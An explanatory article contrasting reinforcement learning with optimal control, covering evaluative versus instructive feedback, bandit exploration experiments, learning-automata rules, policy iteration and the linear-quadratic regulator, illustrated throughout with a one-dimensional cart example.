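# Evaluative and Instructive Feedback: Reinforcement Learning Compared with Optimal Control

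## The control problem, its vocabulary and its two traditions

In a control problem, a person or device chooses a sequence of actions to make a system behave well over time. A refinery controller sets temperatures and flow rates, a robot's software sets motor voltages, and a doctor may adjust a dose every week. Each action has an immediate effect and also changes the situation in which the next action is chosen. This makes the problem hard because an action that looks good now can leave the system in a bad state later.

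Two fields study the control problem. *Optimal control*, a branch of engineering and applied mathematics, starts from a stated cost and, in its classical form, uses a known description of the system to compute the best rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement learning*, a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in animal psychology, improves a rule by trying actions and scoring the results. This scoring is called evaluation, as opposed to instruction, in which a teacher supplies the correct action.

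People often confuse two questions about such systems. One is whether the training signal contains a score for the action taken or the right answer. The other is how much anyone knows in advance about what actions will do. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a Rubik's cube. A person can know exactly what every turn does and still be unable to solve the cube, because they still have to search for good turns.

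### A cart on a track

A cart on a straight track is about the smallest example that has all the parts. Let x be its position relative to a mark at zero and let u be the distance the controller pushes it in one step. The position after the push, x′, and the cost of the step are

x′ = x + u

cost = x² + u²

The x² term penalizes distance from the target, and the u² term penalizes effort. The controller has to bring the cart to rest at zero while minimizing the total cost over infinitely many steps.

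Suppose the cart starts at 4. Leaving it there adds a cost of 16 at every step, so the total grows without limit. A single push of −4 moves it to 0 in one step, for a total cost of 16 + 16 = 32. Pushing it half of the remaining distance each time (−2, then −1, then −0.5, and so on) takes longer but has a total cost of only about 26.7.

### State, action, policy and model

The *state* is the set of variables that, together with future actions, determine how the system will evolve. Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state that does so has the *Markov property*. The single number x is enough for the toy cart because it has no momentum. A real cart keeps rolling after a push, so its state would also need velocity. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, complains that books on reinforcement learning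 never define a state variable, while many control books do. That seems a little harsh on Sutton and Barto, given their requirement for what the state must include.

The *action*, or control input, is what the learner or controller chooses at each step. The boundary between controller and system is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto treat anything the decision maker cannot change arbitrarily as outside it, so a robot's motors and joints usually belong to the system, and the action might be the voltage applied to the motors.

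A *policy* maps each state to an action, u = π(x), or to probabilities over actions, π(u | x). "Push half the remaining distance" is a policy: π(x) = −x/2. The fixed list −2, −1, −0.5 and so on is not a policy, although it gives the same pushes from x = 4. Engineers call acting from a fixed list *open-loop control*, and acting on the observed state *closed-loop control*. If somebody knocks the cart one unit to the right partway through, the fixed list leaves it near 1, where it incurs a cost of about 1 per step indefinitely. The policy halves the extra unit at each step, along with the rest of the error.

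A *model* is a description of how the state changes in response to an action, which a designer or a program can query without acting. The equation x′ = x + u is one. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set the two fields' ways of writing a model side by side. Control engineers, who have physical systems in mind, usually write a function plus a disturbance η:

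x′ = f(x, u) + η

Reinforcement learning researchers write a probability distribution from which the next state comes:

x′ ~ p(· | x, u)

Adding a reward for each step to the second form gives a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. Powell objects that hardly anyone can compute p for a real problem, and that working programs use a transition function instead. He is probably right about the programs, but p is still convenient for stating definitions.

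A model can also be partial. Sutton and Barto describe a program that learns to play noughts and crosses. It can look up the board that each of its own moves would produce, but it has no model of how the opponent will reply.

### Reward, cost and value

Each step yields one number. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the *reward*, r, and maximise it, while control engineers call it the *cost*, c, and minimise it. Since c = −r, the two tasks are the same. According to Vernade and colleagues, control engineers usually aim to reach a target state where the cost is zero, so they tend to assume positive costs elsewhere. The cart example fits this pattern. LaValle's *Terminology*, a textbook passage, connects the word "reinforcement" with the choice of reward, because a good action appears to earn positive reinforcement. LaValle suggests that the field might have been called "cost-based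 learning" if it had worked with costs.

What matters is the total over time, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts today. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10, whereas the undiscounted sum would be infinite. Barto, in a short article that shares the textbook's title, *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting is mathematically the simplest way to deal with interactions of unbounded length. The cart example has no discount (γ = 1) and doesn't need one, because a sensible policy shrinks the cost fast enough to keep the total finite.

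The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state:

V^π(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in x, follow π ]

Here E is the average over any randomness in the system or the policy. Control engineers use the same quantity with the opposite sign, the *cost-to-go* J^π(x) = −V^π(x). Under the half-distance policy, the first step costs x² + x²/4, and each later step costs a quarter of the one before, because the distance halves and the costs are squares. The sum is J^π(x) = (5/3)x², which at x = 4 gives the 26.7 found above.

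The *action-value function* leaves the first action open:

Q^π(x, u) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in x, take u, then follow π ]

In cost form, for the cart under the half-distance policy, this is x² + u² + (5/3)(x + u)². Here are some first pushes from x = 4, each followed by half-distance pushes:

| First push u | Cost of that step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 42.7 |
| −2 (the policy's own choice) | 20 | 26.7 |
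| −2.5 | 22.25 | 26.0 |
| −4 | 32 | 32 |

Doing nothing has the highest reward for one step but the lowest value of the four, because reward measures only the immediate result, while value measures the total over the long run. The table also shows that a slightly harder first push does better than the half-distance policy.

Barto points out that choosing an action with the optimal V requires a model to predict where each action leads one step ahead. With the optimal Q, one can just take the action with the highest value, without a model.

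A reader who moves between the two literatures will meet different words and letters for all of this. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, prints a dictionary of 26 entries. The ones that matter most here, with the usual symbols, are these:

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| agent | controller, decision maker |
| environment | system (or plant) |
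| state, s | state, x |
| action, a | control, u |
| reward, r (maximise) | cost per stage, g (minimise) |
| value function, V | cost-to-go, J = −V |
| action value, Q | Q-factor (a cost, so the sign flips) |
| planning | solving the problem with a known mathematical model |
| learning | solving it without an explicit model |
| learning a model | system identification |

The Q row is misleading. Bertsekas marks rewards and state values as opposites of their control counterparts but lists action values and Q-factors as equal, even though his own formula makes the Q-factor a cost to minimise.

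### Two meanings of feedback

In control engineering, *feedback* is a measurement of the state that the controller uses to choose the next action. In learning, it is a signal that the learner uses to change the policy. Under the policy u = −kx, with k fixed at one half, the cart's controller reads the position and pushes accordingly. This is feedback in the engineering sense, and the policy stays the same from run to run. If the controller also receives the total cost after each run and uses it to adjust k, that is feedback in the learning sense.

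Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made much the same distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. When the results of past performance serve only as numbers for regulating the system, Wiener calls this "the simple feedback of the control engineers". When they can change "the general method and pattern of performance", he considers the process learning. One of his examples is an animal in a maze, which has to register whether its whole plan of running worked, not just its last turn. Another is a telephone exchange at the Philips company, which kept a record of past calls and gave better service to the connections that people used most.

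A controller that learns while it operates runs both loops at once. The terms "evaluative feedback" and "instructive feedback" always use "feedback" in the second sense.

### Where the two traditions came from

Sutton and Barto trace the idea of learning by trial and error to the 1850s, when the philosopher Alexander Bain wrote of learning by "groping and experiment". In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the idea more precisely as the *law of effect*. When a situation recurs, an animal is more likely to repeat a response that was closely followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that was followed by discomfort. Thorndike's terms match most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The situation is the state, the response is the action, and satisfaction is an evaluation that changes the policy. The word "reinforcement" came later, with the 1927 English translation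 of Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes.

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system", a machine that would fill gaps in its instructions at random, cancel these tentative entries after pain and make them permanent after pleasure. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes. Each box represented a position and held beads, with a different colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead to choose each move, and after the game he added or removed beads according to the result.

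Research on trial-and-error learning then declined as many researchers in the 1960s moved to learning from labelled examples. According to Sutton and Barto, some of them believed they were still studying trial and error. Both approaches were applied to the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a controller with instruction from a teacher who could already do the task. Four years later Michie and Chambers used only a failure signal, which came when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. From 1972 on, Harry Klopf did the most to revive trial-and-error research by arguing that work on learning from examples had neglected the drive to get some result from the environment.

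Optimal control has a shorter and simpler history. In the mid-1950s, Richard Bellman and others extended a nineteenth-century theory of Hamilton and Jacobi into an equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Methods that solve a control problem by solving this equation are called *dynamic programming*. Bellman introduced Markov decision processes in 1957, and *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (Powell, 2019) repeats the claim that the phrase "stochastic optimal control" also comes from him. He also named the main obstacle, the "curse of dimensionality", which means that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

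By 1960 one group had a principle for improving behaviour from scores, and the other had an exact theory of good behaviour over time. It took nearly thirty years to join them properly. Sutton and Barto cannot be sure why, but they mainly blame the distance between the disciplines and their different goals. They add that most people saw dynamic programming as a computation done in advance, which needed an accurate model and an analytic solution. In its simplest form, dynamic programming also runs backwards from the last step to the first, while a learner has to go forwards.

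The distance between disciplines seems the best of these explanations, because people on both sides overcame the technical obstacles early. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program adjusted its estimates of how good positions were as it played forwards through a game. Bellman showed in 1956 how dynamic programming could balance trying new actions against using what one already knows. In 1977 Ian Witten published a learning rule for controlling Markov decision processes that belonged to both traditions, but Sutton and Barto found it only in 1981, while finishing closely related work. By then Paul Werbos had been arguing for several years that the two traditions should converge.

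Sutton and Barto date the full union of the two traditions to 1989, when Chris Watkins treated reinforcement learning as the problem of acting well in a Markov decision process without necessarily knowing how the process works. His method, *Q-learning*, estimates the action values of the best policy directly from the learner's experience, without a model.

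## What separates evaluation from instruction

A learner can adjust its policy using a score for what it did, as Michie and Chambers's pole-balancer does, or using the correct action, as Widrow and Smith's does. Sutton and Barto define purely *evaluative feedback* as a score for the action the learner took, which doesn't show whether any other action would have been better or worse. Purely *instructive feedback*, in their definition, indicates the correct action regardless of what the learner did.

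Pure evaluation depends entirely on the action taken, while pure instruction is independent of it. Changing the action while keeping the situation fixed therefore shows which kind of feedback a signal is. Suppose the cart is at 4 and half-distance pushes will follow the first push. If the learner pushes −2, the evaluation is a total cost of 26.7. If it pushes −4, the evaluation is 32. The instruction is −2.5 in both cases, because that first push gives the lowest total.

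In an example from Sutton and Barto, a learner faces a single situation with 100 possible actions and picks action 32. An evaluation might be a score of 7.2, and an instruction might be that action 67 was correct. The instruction lets the learner switch to action 67 at once, but with only the score, it can't tell whether 7.2 is good, because the other 99 actions might all score below 5 or all score above 50.

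A score is useful only when the learner can compare it with something. One simple standard is the average reward so far. The learner makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. Sutton and Barto call such rules *reinforcement comparison* methods.

They also hold that an instruction is more informative than a score even when the instruction is noisy. That is a bit too strong, since a teacher who names actions at random conveys nothing, but the teacher doesn't have to be good. Suppose it names the correct action, 67, in only one lesson out of ten and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other actions. After 100 lessons, 67 will have come up about ten times and each of the others about once. With scores, a learner could have tried each action only once in 100 trials.

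Feedback from a "teacher" can be either evaluative or instructive. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974), a survey of simple learning rules, describes a student who picks one answer from a list and a teacher who replies only "right" or "wrong", sometimes mistakenly. This is evaluation because the teacher is responding to the answer the student picked.

"Error" is another misleading word. In *supervised learning*, or learning from examples labelled with the right output, an error is the mismatch between the learner's output and the correct one, so computing it requires knowing the correct output. In a 2019 look back at forty years of work in the field, Barto stresses that correcting such errors is not trial-and-error learning. A reward can come from a comparison with the right answer, but it doesn't have to. A critic can judge a film to be bad without knowing how to improve it,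 and could even base that judgment on other viewers' reactions without seeing the film. Similarly, one can score an arm movement without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it.

The test above has to apply to what the learner can work out from the signal, not just to the number it receives. The error in supervised learning changes with the action, so the number alone would seem to make it an evaluation. But the learner can work out the correct action from it. If the cart's learner pushes −2, its error is −0.5, and if it pushes −4, its error is +1.5. Adding the error to the push gives −2.5 both times. A bare "push harder" would be directional information, which lies somewhere between a score and a correct answer.

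### Why scores force exploration

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004), describe a person walking around with a mobile phone looking for better reception. The person can learn from each reading of the signal strength how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so they have to move around.

"Best" is a relative property. Barto and Dietterich contrast it with being the entry for Adam Smith in a telephone directory. Anyone who finds that entry recognises it and can stop looking. Whether an action is the better of two depends on both, so a search for the better one has to examine the worse one too. Barto and Dietterich call this a logical necessity.

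The learner must examine the worse action, but it doesn't always have to take it. With the model x′ = x + u, a person can compare two pushes of the cart on paper. A learner that knows no score can exceed 7.2 can stop exploring once it scores 7.2. Sutton and Barto write that evaluation creates the need for exploration, but the need arises only when the learner also doesn't know what the other actions would do. In reinforcement learning it usually doesn't know, so it has to explore, and each time it tries a worse action it earns a worse reward.

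Sutton and Barto measured how learners perform when they do not explore. They used the *k-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, which has one situation, k actions and a random reward for each action. The value of an action is its average reward. They generated 2,000 such problems with ten actions each. The true values came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward was the true value plus noise of the same variance. Each learner had 1,000 plays per problem and estimated the value of each action by averaging the rewards that action had produced.

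A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the first few rewards from the best action were low, and the learner never tried it again. Its average reward levelled off at about 1 per play, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55.

An *ε-greedy* learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. With ε = 0.1, it usually found the best action but could never choose it on more than 91% of plays (the 90% that are greedy plus a tenth of the random ones). With ε = 0.01, it improved more slowly but could eventually choose the best action on up to 99.1% of plays, so it does better if there are enough plays.

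How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the problem. If the rewards had no noise, a learner would know each action's value after trying it once, and the greedy learner might do best. With noisier rewards, the ε-greedy learners would have an even larger advantage than they had here. If the values drift over time, a learner has to keep trying the neglected actions even when each reward has no noise.

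Exploration doesn't have to be random. Barto and Dietterich require only that the learner sometimes take actions whose results it can't work out beforehand. In an example from Sutton and Barto, the learner starts with an estimate of +5 for every action, which is far too high in these problems, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Whatever it tries turns out worse than expected, so that action's estimate drops and the learner moves on to another. It tries every action several times without choosing at random. This method encourages exploration only at the start, so it doesn't help if the actions' values change later.

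With instruction, this conflict between learning and earning reward mostly disappears, because the learner is told the correct answer whatever it does. The conflict returns when the learner can influence which examples it sees, as in active learning. Control engineers study the same conflict under the name *dual control*.

### Guessing the right answer from success or failure

Scores come closest to instructions when there are only two actions and two possible rewards, success and failure. A learner can then try to turn each score into an instruction by assuming that the action it took was correct if it succeeded, and that the other action was correct if it failed. The learner counts how often it has inferred each action to be correct and takes the one with the higher count. In the 1998 first edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto call this the *supervised algorithm*, since it is about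 the closest that supervised learning can get to such a problem.

The supervised algorithm works well when the better action succeeds more than half the time and the worse one less than half the time, because its inference then favours the better action on average, whichever action the learner takes. Sutton and Barto picked two tasks that don't meet this condition and ran several learners 2,000 times on each. The two actions succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 in the low-success task, and 0.8 and 0.9 in the high-success task. In both tasks, the supervised algorithm learned to choose the better action only slightly more than half the time.

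In the low-success task, both actions fail at least 80% of the time. Every failure counts in favour of the other action, so whichever action is ahead in the tally soon loses its lead, and the learner keeps switching. One can calculate the long-run result. The two counts stay about level, which means that each action gets half of the credits. Let f be the share of plays on the better action. The worse action gets a credit when it succeeds or when the better one fails:

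0.1(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.5

This gives f = 4/7, or about 57%.

The high-success task causes the opposite problem. Both actions usually succeed, so whichever takes the lead tends to extend it, and the learner can get stuck on the wrong one. If the learner breaks ties at random, the better action takes the lead from a tie with probability 0.55 and then keeps it forever with probability 8/9. The corresponding probabilities for the worse action are 0.45 and 3/4. The learner therefore settles on the better action in about 59% of runs and on the worse one in about 41%.

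#### The reward-penalty rule

Perhaps the tally is just too crude, and a learner that changes its mind gradually would do better. Sutton and Barto tried two such rules from the study of *learning automata*, which are simple devices that adjust their probabilities of choosing each action. The *linear reward-penalty* rule makes the same inference as the supervised algorithm. It then moves the probability of the action that it infers to be correct a fraction α of the way towards 1. If p₁ is the probability of choosing the first action, there are four possible results of a play:

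| Action taken | Result | Probability | Inferred correct action | New p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | success | p₁s₁ | first | p₁ + α(1 − p₁) |
| first | failure | p₁(1 − s₁) | second | p₁ − αp₁ |
| second | success | (1 − p₁)s₂ | second | p₁ − αp₁ |
| second | failure | (1 − p₁)(1 − s₂) | first | p₁ + α(1 − p₁) |

Weighting the four changes by their probabilities gives the average change in p₁:

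α[(1 − p₁)(1 − s₂) − p₁(1 − s₁)]

The first term is the pull towards the first action when the second one fails, and the other is the pull away from the first action when it fails itself. The successes cancel out. In the long run the average change must be zero, and since the expression is linear in p₁, one can solve directly for the average of p₁:

p₁ = (1 − s₂) / (2 − s₁ − s₂)

In the low-success task, the learner chooses the worse action 0.8/1.7, or about 47%, of the time and the better action about 53%. In the high-success task, it chooses the worse action 0.1/0.3, or about 33%, of the time and the better action about 67%. Sutton and Barto found in their runs that the rule did little, if any, better than the supervised algorithm.

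The result doesn't depend on the step size α, so a smaller α doesn't help. At α = 1, the learner repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. Weatherwax (2007) used this repeat-or-switch rule instead of the tally as the "supervised" learner in a program to reproduce the experiment. This rule's long-run shares are the same 53% and 67%.

The learner performs worse when it has more actions to choose from. Oommen and Thathachar (1985), in *Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean*, show that with any number of actions, the symmetric version of the rule chooses each one in inverse proportion to its probability of failure. With five actions that fail 20%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the time, the learner takes the best one only about 40% of the time. Narendra and Thathachar call such behaviour *expedient*, meaning only that it does better than choosing at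 random.

#### Ignoring failures

The *linear reward-inaction* rule makes one change. After a success it does the same as reward-penalty, but after a failure it does nothing. The average change in the probability p₂ of the better action becomes

αp₁p₂(s₂ − s₁)

This is positive whenever the second action is better, however high or low the two success rates are. The reward-penalty rule lacks this property because it treats a failure as evidence for the other action, even if the other action fails nearly as often. According to Narendra and Thathachar, the change makes the rule nearly optimal if the step size is small enough.

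In Sutton and Barto's runs, reward-inaction eventually did very well on the low-success task but not on the high-success one, and it learned slowly on both. The average change is the same in the two tasks, since s₂ − s₁ is 0.1 in each, but the noise differs. In the high-success task, the learner reinforces whatever action it has just taken on roughly 85% of plays, compared with 15% in the low-success task, so early luck can lead it to settle on the wrong action. Kaelbling (1996) notes in *Learning Automata* that the rule always ends up choosing one action with certainty, sometimes the wrong one.

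How often this happens depends on the step size. If one treats p₂ as a random walk with small steps that starts at one half, the probability of ending on the better action is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−d/(αs̄)))

Here d is the difference between the two success rates and s̄ is their average. With α = 0.1, the value in Weatherwax's program, this comes to more than 99% in the low-success task but only about 76% in the high-success task. With α = 0.01, it is above 99% in both, but the learner needs about ten times as many plays. The improvement fits Kaelbling's remark that a small enough step makes the wrong ending as rare as one likes.

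#### Keeping separate averages

For comparison, Sutton and Barto also ran an ε-greedy learner, which averages the rewards of each action separately and so needs no assumption about what one action's failure implies about the other. Given enough plays, its estimates approach 0.1 and 0.2 in one task and 0.8 and 0.9 in the other, and it favours the better action in both. Learning is slow because, with ε = 0.1, the action with the lower estimate gets only about 5% of the plays. That gives 50 trials in 1,000, enough to estimate a success rate of 0.2 to within about 0.06.

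The same 5% also limits the learner to choosing the better action 95% of the time. Stone asked a class at the University of Texas why reward-inaction did better in this experiment than the learner with action values, apparently on the low-success task. This limit may be part of the answer, since reward-inaction eventually stops exploring and so doesn't have it. The ε-greedy learner is still the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which task they face because, unlike reward-inaction, it can recover from a bad start.

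### When the guess recovers an instruction

An exercise by Sutton and Barto shows exactly when the supervised algorithm's inference is sound. There is one situation with two actions, and an unreliable teacher names the wrong action with probability y and the correct one otherwise. This becomes a binary bandit if the learner succeeds when its action agrees with the teacher and fails when it doesn't.

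The correct action then succeeds with probability 1 − y and the incorrect one with probability y, so the two probabilities add up to one. Whenever the teacher is right more than half the time, the correct action's probability is above a half and the incorrect action's is below it. The task is then in the easy region, and the supervised algorithm works.

The learner can infer the teacher's answer with certainty, whichever action it took. The teacher named that action if the signal shows agreement, and the other one if it shows disagreement. The signal is therefore an instruction by Sutton and Barto's test, even though it arrives as a score. The tally becomes a count of the teacher's votes. With a teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority after 101 lessons is correct in about 98% of cases.

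The reward-penalty rule makes poor use of the same votes. When s₁ + s₂ = 1, its long-run probability of choosing the first action is s₁. With the 60% teacher, it keeps choosing the correct action only 60% of the time, while the tally's accuracy approaches 100%. Both the tally and the ε-greedy learner fail when the teacher is wrong more than half the time, because they can only score agreement with the teacher.

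The two success probabilities add up to 0.3 in the low-success task and 1.7 in the high-success task. They would add up to 1 if a teacher were naming a single correct action each time. With more than two actions, a failure also no longer identifies the correct one. If action 32 out of 100 fails, 99 candidates remain. And with a reward like 7.2, it isn't clear what should count as a failure.

### Can one kind of problem become the other?

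One might object that evaluation and instruction differ only in form. A noisy instruction has just been converted into a score and back, so perhaps any problem of one kind can be rewritten as the other.

Barto and Dietterich point out that a supervised problem can be converted into a reinforcement learning problem by using its *loss*, the number that measures how wrong an output is, with the sign reversed as the reward. The best action stays the same, but the problem usually becomes harder. If there are 100 actions, and the reward is 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other, a learner that could have been told the answer in one lesson now needs about 50 tries on average to find it. Barto and Dietterich see no clear reason to make this conversion.

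How much information the conversion loses depends on what the learner knows about the reward. Suppose the reward is minus the square of the distance from the right number, so action 32 scores −1,225. A learner that knows this formula can tell that the right number is 35 away, so it must be 67, since −3 isn't on the list. Action 60 would score −49, which leaves both 53 and 67 possible, and one more try would decide between them. A learner that doesn't know the formula can't work out the distance from the score, so it has to search.

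The reverse conversion fails in general, because the correct action is missing from the data. Write R(u) for the average reward of action u and u* for the best action. The natural loss for choosing u is the *regret*, the reward that the learner missed:

R(u*) − R(u)

A supervised learner could reduce this loss if someone supplied it, but computing it requires R(u*), which in practice means finding u*. Once the learner knows u*, it no longer needs the loss.

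A more promising idea is to use supervised learning on what the learner does observe, which is pairs of actions and rewards. It can fit a function h that predicts the reward of each action and then take the action with the highest prediction. Plenty of learners do something like this, and even the averages of the ε-greedy learner are a simple case. But a good fit and a good choice are different goals, as a small example with three actions shows:

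| Action | True reward | Prediction with small errors | Prediction with large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 9.6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 9.4 | 20 |

The predictions with small errors would score better in supervised learning, but they lead the learner to take B. The other predictions lead it to the best action despite their large errors. As Barto and Dietterich put it, h need only have its maximum in the right place. One can also require h to rank the actions already tried in the right order, but the result is no longer an ordinary supervised problem.

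Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in where their data come from. Standard supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution, so a learner that does well on past examples should also do well on new ones from the same distribution. A reinforcement learner's examples depend on the actions it chooses. If it never takes action C, it has no data on C, and fitting h more carefully to A and B won't help. The learner still has to decide what to try next, which is the exploration problem again.

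Barto and Dietterich concede that researchers don't fully agree on these distinctions, and that modern algorithms can blur them or even make them irrelevant. This seems right about algorithms, since many reinforcement learners contain a part that predicts future reward and corrects its own errors, much as a supervised learner does. Barto describes the simplest of these predictors as unusual supervised learning algorithms. But the target in such a correction is an amount of reward, not an action. Even a learner that predicts the reward from its actions very well still has to compare them to find out which one to take.

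## Designing a controller from a known model

A designer who knows that x′ = x + u and that each step carries a penalty of x² + u² can work out the best pushes before the cart moves. The only difficulty is that the value of each push depends on later pushes.

Bellman's way round this starts from J*(x), the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from state x. For the cart it satisfies

J*(x) = min over u of [ x² + u² + J*(x + u) ]

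The best total from x is the cost of one step plus the best total from wherever that step leads. If someone could improve the later part of an optimal plan, they could improve the whole plan, so it wouldn't have been optimal. With rewards, discounting and randomness, the same *Bellman optimality equation* reads

V*(x) = max over u of { r(x, u) + γ E[ V*(x′) ] }

A designer who knows J* or V* only has to look one step ahead to choose an optimal action. The unknown function appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so finding it requires solving that equation.

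### Evaluate, improve, repeat

The best-known method of dynamic programming is *policy iteration*. It starts from some policy and alternates between two steps.

The evaluation step computes the policy's value function. If there are finitely many states, the values satisfy a system of simultaneous linear equations, one per state, as Sutton and Barto describe in *Dynamic Programming*. Each equation relates a state's value to the values of its possible successors. A program can solve the system directly, or it can start with all values at zero and apply the equations repeatedly, as Vernade and colleagues describe. With a discount factor of 0.9, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth.

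The improvement step then picks, in each state, the action with the best action value under the old policy. The new policy can't be worse than the old one, because taking the new action once and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout, and the same argument applies at every later step. If no action changes, the policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal.

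On the cart, one can do both steps by hand. A policy u = −kx has the cost-to-go Px², where

P = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

For the half-distance policy this gives 5/3, as before. Minimising x² + u² + (5/3)(x + u)² over u gives the improved policy u = −(5/8)x. In general, the new k is P/(1 + P).

| Round | k | P | Total cost from x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.66667 | 26.667 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 89/55 ≈ 1.61818 | 25.891 |
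| 2 | 89/144 | 28657/17711 ≈ 1.61803 | 25.889 |

After two rounds the total is within a ten-millionth of the best possible.

One can also fix a deadline and work backwards from it. P starts at 0 because no penalties remain when there are no steps left. Each earlier step replaces P with 1 + P/(1 + P), which gives 1, 3/2, 8/5, 21/13 and so on. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010) prove in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* that these are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. With one, two, three and four steps left, k is 0, 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13. It is 0 on the last step because a push then takes effort but has no benefit until after the deadline. Pushing half the distance is optimal with two steps left. The best policy therefore depends on the time remaining when there is a deadline, but is the same at every step when there isn't.

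### The curse of dimensionality

This was easy because a single number, P, described the cost-to-go at every position. Most problems have no such formula, so a program has to store a separate value for each state, or for each point on a grid if the state is continuous.

A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 points for the toy cart and 10,000 for a cart with velocity. Vernade and colleagues use the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, as their example. Its joint angles and speeds alone make 12 variables, so a grid over them has 10²⁴ points. Halving the spacing multiplies that number by 4,096.

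Dynamic programming runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but this efficiency helps little when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the system is random, the program must also average over the possible next states at each grid point.

Control engineers have mostly avoided the grid, either by choosing problems whose cost-to-go has a formula or by computing an action only for the system's current state.

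### The linear-quadratic regulator

The cart belongs to the most important family of problems with a formula. Doubling the starting distance and every push doubles every later position, so each step costs four times as much. The same holds for any other factor, which means that the optimal cost-to-go must have the form Px². Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ]

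The bracket is smallest where its slope is zero, at 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so

u = −P/(1 + P) · x

With this push, the last two terms in the bracket add up to P/(1 + P) · x². Dividing by x² leaves

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1

The positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. The other solution is negative, which a sum of squares can't be. Since P + 1 = P², the fraction P/(1 + P) is just 1/P, and the optimal policy is

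u = −0.618x

Each step leaves about 38% of the error. Starting from 4, the cart moves to 1.53, 0.58 and 0.22, for a total cost of 25.9. The half-distance policy's total cost is only 3% higher.

With several state variables and actions, x and u become vectors and the constants become matrices:

x′ = Ax + Bu

cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Q and R set the price of errors and effort, and other weights would give a different policy. The optimal cost-to-go is xᵀPx, where P solves the *Riccati equation*:

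P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The first term is the cost of the present step, and the next is the future cost if the controller does nothing now. The last term is the amount that the best action saves. That action is

u = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA x

Setting every matrix to 1 gives the cart's equation again.

*Local Solutions of the Dynamic Programming Equations* gives two conditions under which the equation has a unique solution of the right kind. The pair (A, B) has to be *stabilisable*, meaning that the actions can drive to zero any part of the state that wouldn't decay by itself. The pair (A, Q^½) has to be *detectable*, meaning that any such part affects the cost. Without detectability, a controller could let part of the state grow forever without adding to the cost.

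With 12 state variables, P contains 78 different numbers, compared with the 10²⁴ values on the grid. Random bumps that average zero don't change the optimal policy, because no push can cancel a bump before it happens. They only add a constant average cost per step.

### Planning a few steps at a time

In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller measures the present state and uses the model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon. It applies only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan, so it doesn't need a formula that covers every state. Frauenknecht, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *RLLBC-Lib*, a code library for teaching, call this optimising "in a receding horizon fashion", because each new plan ends one step later than the last.

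With the cart at 4 and a horizon of three steps, the plan is to push −2.4, then −0.8, then 0. The controller pushes −2.4, discards the rest of the plan, and makes a new one from the cart's new position. If the cart arrives at 1.6 as predicted, the new plan starts with −0.96 rather than −0.8, because the horizon is again three steps. If a bump leaves the cart at 2.6, the new plan starts with −1.56.

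This controller always pushes 60% of the remaining distance, and its total cost is within 0.1% of the optimum. But with a horizon of one step, it would never move the cart, because the plan would end before a push could reduce the cost. A good remedy is to add a cost for the state in which each plan ends. If this added cost is 1.618 times the square of the final position, it accounts for all costs beyond the horizon, and the first action is optimal however short the plan is.

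#### Limits on states and actions

MPC is attractive mainly because it handles constraints, which the Riccati formula does not account for. From x = 400, the formula gives a push of −247, even if the motor cannot push that hard. An MPC planner considers only sequences that respect the limits according to the model. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, finding the best sequence is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves reliably. A nonlinear model usually makes the problem harder, and the software may find a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

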